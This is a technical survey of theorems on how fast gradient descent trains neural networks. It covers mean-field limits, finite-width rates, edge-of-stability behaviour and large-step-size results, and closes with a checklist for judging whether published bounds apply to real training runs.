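Other linear methods with fixed, hand-designed or random features reach 82% to 84% on the same test. The linearised networks' low training accuracies complicate the comparison. These networks have more than enough weights to fit the data, and Chizat and colleagues attribute their failure to poor conditioning, meaning a large ratio between the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues. So part of the gap comes from slow optimisation rather than worse features. Chizat and colleagues also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. Even so, an iteration bound for lazy training applies to a different process from the one that produced the 90% classifiers.

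### A network as a distribution over neurons

Mean-field theory drops the restriction by letting the width go to infinity at a = 1. The output is then an average over neurons, and only their distribution μ matters:

f(x) = ∫ w φ(θ, x) dμ(w, θ),

where θ holds a neuron's input weights, w is its output weight and φ is its activation. Mixing two distributions mixes their outputs in the same proportions, so a convex loss is also convex as a function of μ. This does not make training easy, because gradient descent can only move neurons continuously and cannot transfer them to wherever they would help.

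Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, among others, proved in 2018 that over any fixed training time, the neurons of a finite network follow a limiting flow of μ more closely as the width grows. They also used this description to prove a convergence result for SGD with added noise. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) showed that if the initial distribution covers the parameter space and the noiseless flow converges, its limit is a global minimum of the training loss.

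The argument is by contradiction. For the mean squared loss, the output weight of a neuron at θ changes at the rate −g(θ), with

g(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) φ(θ, xᵢ).

If g is zero for every θ, no change to the distribution can lower the loss, so μ is a minimum. If training instead settled at a μ for which g(θ) is nonzero somewhere, a neuron near that θ whose output weight has the opposite sign to g would keep growing at a roughly constant speed. Its input weights would also move, but in the direction that increases |g|. The neuron would never stop moving, which contradicts the assumption that training had settled. Covering the parameter space ensures that some neurons are always placed to grow in this way.

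Chizat and Bach's proof covers ReLU-like neurons, whose output doubles when their weights double, and bounded neurons with a single output. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, extend the argument to smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, to networks with several outputs, and to a single attention layer, where the number of heads corresponds to the width. Some of these cases need extra non-degeneracy conditions. Their proof also allows Gaussian initial weights, whereas the earlier one required some of the initial weights to be bounded. It still assumes that the flow converges, and then identifies the limit.

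### Why the limit gives no step count

None of these noiseless theorems bounds how long the flow takes to converge. A loss that falls like 1/log t converges to zero, but it reaches 0.001 only at t = e^1000. For some targets, slow convergence is unavoidable. Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna (2022), in *On Feature Learning in Neural Networks with Global Convergence Guarantees*, cite a proof that when a shallow network learns a general Lipschitz function from its expected loss, the convergence rate must worsen sharply as the input dimension grows.

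The order of the limits causes a second difficulty. As the width grows, the finite network follows the flow over a fixed time, but the flow reaches the minimum only as time grows. If small differences between the network and the flow can grow like eᵗ, a network with m neurons has an error of order eᵗ/√m at time t. Keeping this error below 0.1 at t = 20 takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ neurons.

The covering condition is also hard to meet. In 100 dimensions, it takes more than 10³⁰ neurons to have one within 30° of every direction. Training may need far less than full coverage, but the escape argument does not show how much is enough.

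### Rates for finite networks and for noisy training

Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna obtain a rate at finite width by restricting the data. They train the input weights of a two-layer network under mean-field scaling, with output weights fixed at ±c and the step size raised in proportion to m. Under gradient flow the summed squared loss F satisfies

dF/dt ≤ −2c² λ_min(G) q F.

Here G is the matrix of inner products xᵢ·xⱼ/d, λ_min(G) is its smallest eigenvalue, and q is the neurons' average squared slope on the example where that average is lowest. G does not depend on the weights, so the weights can move far as long as enough neurons keep a nonzero slope. With c = λ_min(G) = 1 and q = ¼, the loss falls a thousandfold in 14 units of time.

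The theorem uses a large width to keep q away from zero. If the activation's slope is never below 0.1, q is at least 0.01 however far the weights move, so the inequality gives a linear rate at any width. This rate still requires λ_min(G) to be positive, which is possible only if the inputs are linearly independent, and therefore only if n ≤ d. Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna remove this condition on the data by passing the inputs through a fixed, wide random layer and training only the layer after it.

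Noise offers another way to a rate. Suppose each step of size η also adds Gaussian noise of variance 2ητ to every weight, and weight decay adds (c/2)‖u‖² to the loss for a neuron with weights u. In the infinite-width limit, this noisy gradient descent minimises the regularised loss plus τ∫ μ log μ, an entropy term that rewards spread-out distributions. Let Δ be the gap between this objective and its minimum. Two inequalities bound Δ:

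- Convexity gives Δ ≤ τ · KL(μ, μ̂), where KL is the relative entropy and μ̂ is the distribution that the noise would produce if the current pull on the neurons stayed fixed.
- A log-Sobolev inequality for μ̂ with constant ρ, which measures how fast noise mixes, gives dΔ/dt ≤ −2ρτ² · KL(μ, μ̂).

Together they give dΔ/dt ≤ −2ρτΔ. If the unregularised loss contributes at most B in size to any neuron's potential, ρ is at least (c/τ)exp(−2B/τ), so

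Δ(t) ≤ exp(−2c e^(−2B/τ) t) Δ(0).

With c = 0.1 and B = 1, a thousandfold reduction takes 255 units of time at τ = 1 but 1.7 × 10¹⁰ at τ = 0.1. Strong noise gives a faster guaranteed rate but blurs the solution, and the minimum of the regularised objective generally has a positive training loss. Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna therefore describe an earlier exponential rate for this method as a result for over-regularised problems.

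The derivation assumes infinite width and continuous time. If m neurons are independent draws from μ, the output differs from its limit by about 1/√m, so an error of 0.01 requires on the order of 10,000 neurons. Neurons trained together influence one another, so a complete finite-width bound must also account for how these errors build up during training and for the bias from finite steps.

### A stationary point can have a high loss

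For deep networks of finite width without such restrictions, the available theorems bound the gradient instead of the loss. With H as the tangent kernel at the current weights, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality for the summed squared loss F becomes

F ≤ ‖∇F‖²/(2λ_min(H)).

A small gradient implies a small loss only if λ_min(H) is not also small. In the two-weight network used earlier, with F = ½(ab − 1)², the gradient at a = b = 0.01 has length 0.014, but the loss is 0.49990, almost the same as its value of ½ at the stationary point (0, 0). The kernel at a = b = 0.01 is a² + b² = 0.0002, so the inequality only bounds the loss by about ½.

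Wang proves that each step with a suitable η multiplies the mean loss by at most 1 − ημₛ/n, where μₛ is the smallest kernel eigenvalue at step s. Every μₛ is positive, but they may have no common positive lower bound, so the product of these factors need not go to zero. For example, when gradient flow on the two-weight network starts from (1, −1), the kernel stays positive but tends to zero, and the loss falls from 2 to a limit of ½.

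That starting point is exceptional, and Wang's theorem excludes a set of starting points that has probability zero. Wang also proves that every stationary point outside a set of zero volume is a global minimum. But training can approach a point in that set from outside, so the theorem guarantees only a small gradient.

The width condition applies to a single block near the output, which needs more neurons than n times the output dimension. For 50,000 images and ten outputs, that means more than 500,000 neurons. The step size is of order (1 + √(rL))^(−q), where L is the depth and q is an unspecified constant. The bottleneck dimension r is the largest value, across all weight matrices, of a matrix's smaller dimension. If every matrix has a narrow side, the step size does not depend on the largest width. In an ordinary network with consecutive hidden layers of width m, however, r is m, so the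 step size does depend on width. This result also assumes a gradient threshold of at least order 1/√(rL). With r = 100 and L = 10, the threshold is about 0.03, ignoring constants, and the theorem does not cover training below it.

Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, need no condition on the width, the data or the initial weights. For fully connected networks with smooth activations, they prove that the smallest squared gradient norm in T steps is

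O(1/T^(1/L)),

where L counts the weight matrices. With one hidden layer this is 1/√T.

The exponent 1/L in the rate comes from letting the weights grow. The curvature of the loss can increase like ‖W‖^(2L−2), so Mu and Klabjan divide the step size by a polynomial of that degree. Each step, of size η, then lowers the loss by at least η‖∇F‖²/(2L), so the sum of η‖∇F‖² over the run is at most 2L times the initial loss. They show that ‖W‖^(2L−2) grows no faster than T^((L−1)/L). The T step sizes therefore add up to at least order T^(1/L), and dividing the bounded sum by this total gives a rate of 1/T^(1/L). If the weights stay bounded, the rate improves to 1/T.

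Reducing the bound on the squared gradient tenfold takes 100 times as many steps with two weight matrices (one hidden layer) and 10¹⁰ times as many with ten. In experiments where layers shared weights to keep the number of parameters fixed, deeper networks trained more slowly, except that a two-layer network stalled at a higher loss. Mu and Klabjan leave open whether the exponent 1/L is necessary.

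The theorem requires no minimum width, but the step size it allows shrinks as the width grows. For a network with 100 inputs between −1 and 1, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, standard initial weights and an initial squared loss of 1, the formula gives a step size of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. Quadrupling the width makes the step size about 16 times smaller. The paper's experiments used a tuned constant instead of the one in the formula. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks because their gradient is discontinuous.

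### When a second neuron slows training

Extra neurons can also make convergence to zero loss much slower. In *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, Xu and Du (2023) train a sum of m ReLU neurons to imitate one ReLU neuron. The loss is the expected squared error over Gaussian inputs rather than over a finite training set. Yehudai and Shamir had shown that the loss falls as exp(−Ω(T)) when m = 1. Xu and Du prove that it falls as Θ(T^(−3)) for every m ≥ 2. Their upper bound is for gradient descent and their lower bound is for gradient flow.

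Two neurons on opposite sides of v, at the same angle θ to it, show the cause. Suppose their weights already add up to v. Their combined output is then correct except on inputs that switch on one neuron but not the other, or that fall between a neuron's boundary and that of v. These inputs have probability of order θ and squared errors of order θ², so the loss is of order θ³. The gradient is only of order θ², and under gradient flow

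dθ/dt ≈ −θ²/π.

The angle therefore shrinks like π/t, and the loss F like 1.6/t³ if v has length 1. A Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality would require a gradient norm of at least order F^(1/2), but here it is of order F^(2/3), which is much smaller near the minimum.

The table gives the gradient-flow time to reach each target for this pair, starting at θ = 45°, and for one neuron that points along v and starts at the same loss of 0.045. Gradient descent with a small step size η takes about t/η steps to cover a gradient-flow time t.

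| Target loss | One neuron | Two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4 | 9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 11 | 116 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 18 | 1,178 |
| 10⁻¹² | 25 | 11,800 |

Adding the second neuron roughly doubles the time needed to reach a modest accuracy, and the large slowdown appears only at very small losses. The slowdown also disappears if all the neurons start identical or exactly parallel to v, but both have probability zero under random initialization.

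Xu and Du's theorem requires initial weights smaller than ‖v‖ by a factor of m^4226, which is about 10¹²⁷² for two neurons. But their simulations showed the slowdown with more than one neuron at an ordinary initial scale of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05.

This result is consistent with the linear rates for wide networks, which apply to a finite training set with a positive λ0. When the loss is an expectation over all inputs, the corresponding eigenvalues have no positive lower bound. Xu and Du's upper and lower bounds have the same power of T but depend on m in different ways, so they do not show whether each added neuron slows training further, for example whether 200 neurons are slower than 100.

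## Checking the bounds against measured training

Most of the widths these theorems require are too large to build, so a test on a real network has to check the properties that the width is meant to guarantee. In the proof by Du and colleagues, a large width keeps the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel above λ0/2 and keeps most neurons from switching on or off. Both can be measured during training. If the eigenvalue stays above λ0/2 throughout a run with a small step size η, the squared error after k steps is at most about exp(−ηλ0k) times its initial value, however narrow the network is.

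### What to log

The most direct measurement is the number of steps needed to reach a target loss at several widths, with the same data and several random starts per width. Using more than one target helps, because training can reach a loose target before it has fit the slow directions. The other quantities show whether the near-initialisation argument applies. For the two-layer ReLU network with output scale 1/√m and a fixed step size, the argument predicts the following once the network is wide.

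| Quantity | Effect of quadrupling the width |
|---|---|
| Steps to a target loss | None |
| Distance of all the weights together from their start | None |
| Largest distance of any one neuron from its start | Halves |
| Share of neuron–input pairs that have switched | Halves |
| Change in the kernel since the start | Halves |

If the distance the weights move per neuron does not fall as the network widens, they are not staying close to their initial values, and a bound based on λ0 doesn't apply to the run.

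The kernel's extreme eigenvalues are harder to compute because, for 50,000 examples, the kernel has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes in double precision. Computing the kernel on a random subset of 1,000 examples gives an upper bound on the full kernel's smallest eigenvalue and a lower bound on its largest. The subset can therefore show that a step size is too large, but not that it is small enough.

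### What the experiment of Du and colleagues tested

In the experiment by Du and colleagues, with n = d = 1,000 and 100 epochs of full gradient descent, wider networks converged faster, switched fewer of their neurons and moved less. Random inputs in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, so H∞ is close to (XXᵀ + I)/4. With n = d, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ range from about 0 to 4, which puts λ0 near 0.25 and ‖H∞‖ near 1.25. In the fixed-kernel model with η = 1/‖H∞‖, the squared error falls by a factor of 1,000 in at most 16 steps. With the theorem's step size, λ0/n² with the constant set to 1, it would fall by less than 0.01% in 100 steps. The experiment must therefore have used a step size far larger than the theorem permits to show differences in speed between widths.

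Neurons also move much less than the bound allows. The theorem allows each neuron to move about 19,600/√m, but in the fixed-kernel model a typical neuron moves about 61/√m by the end of training, or 0.6 when the width m is 10,000. Testing the exponent of m would require measuring the slope of distance against width on logarithmic axes.

Du and colleagues' explanation for the faster convergence, a larger smallest eigenvalue in wider networks, is plausible, but they did not measure eigenvalues.

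### Batch size and width

A comparison across widths can also mislead if the batch size changes. *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* defines the noise scale of SGD as ηn/B divided by the square of the initial weight scale. In its experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20 random starts per setting, the noise scale that gave the best test accuracy grew in proportion to the width. This held for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks without batch normalisation.

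Under the NTK parameterisation with a fixed η, the best batch size therefore falls as 1/m. Going from 256 to 1,024 neurons cuts the best batch size to a quarter and quadruples the steps per epoch. The best batch size was chosen by test accuracy after long training, so the result does not show that a wider network needs more steps to reach a given training loss. But someone who tunes the batch size for test accuracy will see the steps per epoch grow with width.

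### The edge of stability

The convergence proofs for the squared loss keep the largest curvature below 2/η, the threshold beyond which gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that ordinary training does not stay below it. They tracked the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It rose until it reached 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. The loss went up and down over short stretches but kept falling over long ones. (Momentum changes the threshold. For the common Polyak form with parameter β it is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at β = 0.9.)

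In one run, a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons trained on 5,000 CIFAR10 images with step size η = 0.01. After the sharpness passed 200, the weights oscillated with growing amplitude for about 215 steps before the loss spiked. Training then recovered without any change to the step size.

Near a good fit under the squared loss, the sharpness is approximately ‖H‖ for the summed loss and ‖H‖/n for the mean, so a large rise in sharpness means the kernel has changed. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The largest stable step size at the start of training would have been about 350 times too large at peak sharpness. A proof that allows the kernel to change by only a fraction of λ0 does not apply to such a run.

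Training can stay below the threshold throughout if the step size is small enough, but it is slow. With the cross-entropy loss, the small network took 3,700 steps at such a step size and 1,000 at a larger one. The sharpness rose less in wider networks, under both the standard and the NTK parameterisation. This is consistent with the theory, in which the kernel stops changing as the width grows.

The usual proof that each step lowers the loss fails at the edge of stability, and theory there is still limited. *Product-Stability* (2026) analyses convergence for a loss that depends only on the product of two weights, starting near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η. *Edge Flow* (2026) presents a continuous-time model that reproduces the spikes in the loss and the oscillation of the sharpness. For SGD, where the sharpness does not settle at 2/η, *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*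 (2026) describes a substitute called batch sharpness, which averages a directional curvature over batches.

### Steps that first raise the loss

A step size can also be too large from the start and still work. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, solve a two-layer linear network with m hidden neurons, one input equal to 1 and the label 0. Its output f and its kernel H, here a single number, follow exact equations:

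f(k+1) = (1 − ηH + η²f²/m) f

H(k+1) = H + (ηf²/m)(ηH − 4),

with f and H on the right taken at step k. The kernel starts near 2. In an infinitely wide network it stays there, and training diverges for η above 1. At finite width, f grows until f²/m matters, and for η below 2 the second equation then shrinks the kernel until the step size is stable. With m = 1,000, η = 1.5 and f = 1 at the start, the equations give:

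| Step | Loss f²/2 | Kernel H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.12 |

Training succeeds even though the kernel loses 94% of its value, while the proof by Du and colleagues allows it to lose at most half. Early in training, the error roughly doubles at each step until it is of order √m, where m is the width. This takes about ½ log₂ m steps, so quadrupling the width adds one step.

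The large step is no faster here, because η = ½ fits the example almost exactly in a single step. Its advantage in practice is test accuracy, which Lewkowycz and colleagues often found to be highest in this range of step sizes. In their experiments with the squared loss, ReLU networks could be trained with step sizes up to about 12 divided by the largest kernel eigenvalue at the start of training, compared with 4 divided by that eigenvalue in the linear model.

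### What large steps provably gain

With the logistic loss, large steps can provably speed up training. The curvature shrinks as the loss falls, so a step size η that is unstable at the start becomes stable once the loss reaches about 1/η. After t further steps the loss is of order 1/(γ²ηt), so a larger η helps as long as the unstable phase takes fewer steps than the larger η later saves.

For a linear classifier on separable data with margin γ, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2024 that the unstable phase lasts at most on the order of η/γ² steps. If η is proportional to the total number of steps T, the final loss therefore falls as 1/T², up to logarithms. Several papers from 2026 shorten the unstable phase. In two dimensions, *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that the number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε does not depend on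 ε once η is large enough. For any dimension, Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, bound the number of steps by a power of log(1/ε). Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, prove a bound that does not depend on ε for any number of classes. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors in the first row and constants in the next two.

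| Result | Step size | Steps to loss ε |
|---|---|---|
| Wu, Bartlett and colleagues | 1/√ε | 1/(γ²√ε) |
| *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, two dimensions | At least 1/(ε(γn + 1)) | n/γ + log(1/γ)/γ² |
| Gong and Li | 1/ε | (n/γ⁴) log³(e/γ) logᵖ(1/ε) |
| Musat and Boumal | Above a threshold set by the dataset and ε | At most 4n/γ² + 1 |

For γ = 0.1 and data of rank 114 or more, Gong and Li's formula gives an exponent of p = 228. At ε = 10⁻⁷, the factor logᵖ(1/ε) is about 10²⁷⁵, while 1/(γ²√ε) is about 300,000. The newer bound is better only for far smaller ε or for data with a low rank or a large margin.

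A bound that covers all datasets must grow with η. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, prove that for a fixed number of examples and a small enough margin, the longest unstable phase is of order (log η) to the power min(n, d) − 2. This is consistent with Musat and Boumal's result because Wen and colleagues choose the hardest dataset for each η, whereas Musat and Boumal fix the dataset first and then raise η. As η grows, gradient descent on a fixed dataset approaches the perceptron algorithm, which finds a perfect classifier after a bounded number of corrections.

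With SGD, an unlucky batch can push a run back into the unstable phase. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) shows that such runs return to the stable phase, but its bound on the best expected loss contains a term of order η/(γ²t), so it gives no speed-up for large η. *SGD with Large Learning Rates* (Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) proves that with high probability a run stays stable once its loss is low enough. With η = cT for a small enough constant c, the loss after the last step is then of order 1/T².

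The November theorem also covers two-layer networks under mean-field scaling with step size ηm, and it needs no minimum width. It does require that a linear classifier separate the classes with margin γ, and that the activation's slope stay between some α > 1/(1 + γ) and 1. For γ = 0.1, the slope must stay above about 0.91, so the activation is almost linear.

The test trained 16 neurons on features that a pretrained network extracted from 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, with T between 1,600 and 6,400. The final loss fell at a rate close to 1/T², but the step sizes were far larger than the theorem seems to allow. Its bound on the unstable phase allows only c of order γ̃⁴δ²B/n, where γ̃ = α(1 + γ) − 1, B is the batch size and δ is the failure probability. With the test's α = 0.95 and B = 80, and assuming γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that is about 10⁻⁹, whereas the runs used c between 0.8 and 3.2.

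### A checklist for published bounds

The table applies six questions to the test-error theorem of Li and colleagues for deep ReLU classifiers.

| Question | Why it matters | Answer for this theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Is the loss a sum or a mean? | The step size changes by a factor of n | Mean logistic loss |
| What is the parameterisation? | Only the step size times the kernel affects the speed | √(2/m) after each hidden layer, weights of variance 1, η at most 4/(5L) |
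| Do λ0 or γ depend on n? | They can hide growth in the steps and the width | The theorem treats γ as given, but random labels make it of order 1/√n |
| Which layers does training change? | Each trained layer adds to the kernel | All hidden layers; the output weights stay at ±1 |
| Which iterate does the bound cover? | The last network can be worse than the best or the average | The average loss over all T steps |
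| Could anyone build the width? | Otherwise the theorem covers no real run | n³dL¹⁶/γ⁸, without constants and logarithms |

The theorem bounds the average test loss of the T networks, which is also the expected test loss of one chosen at random. It gives no guarantee for the last network.

The paper's experiment on noisy XOR, with n = 64, d = 6 and one hidden layer, used 128 neurons. For the same setup, the width formula gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ neurons at a margin of 0.1. The theorem suggests how the error should scale in a network of 128 neurons, but measurements are needed to check this.
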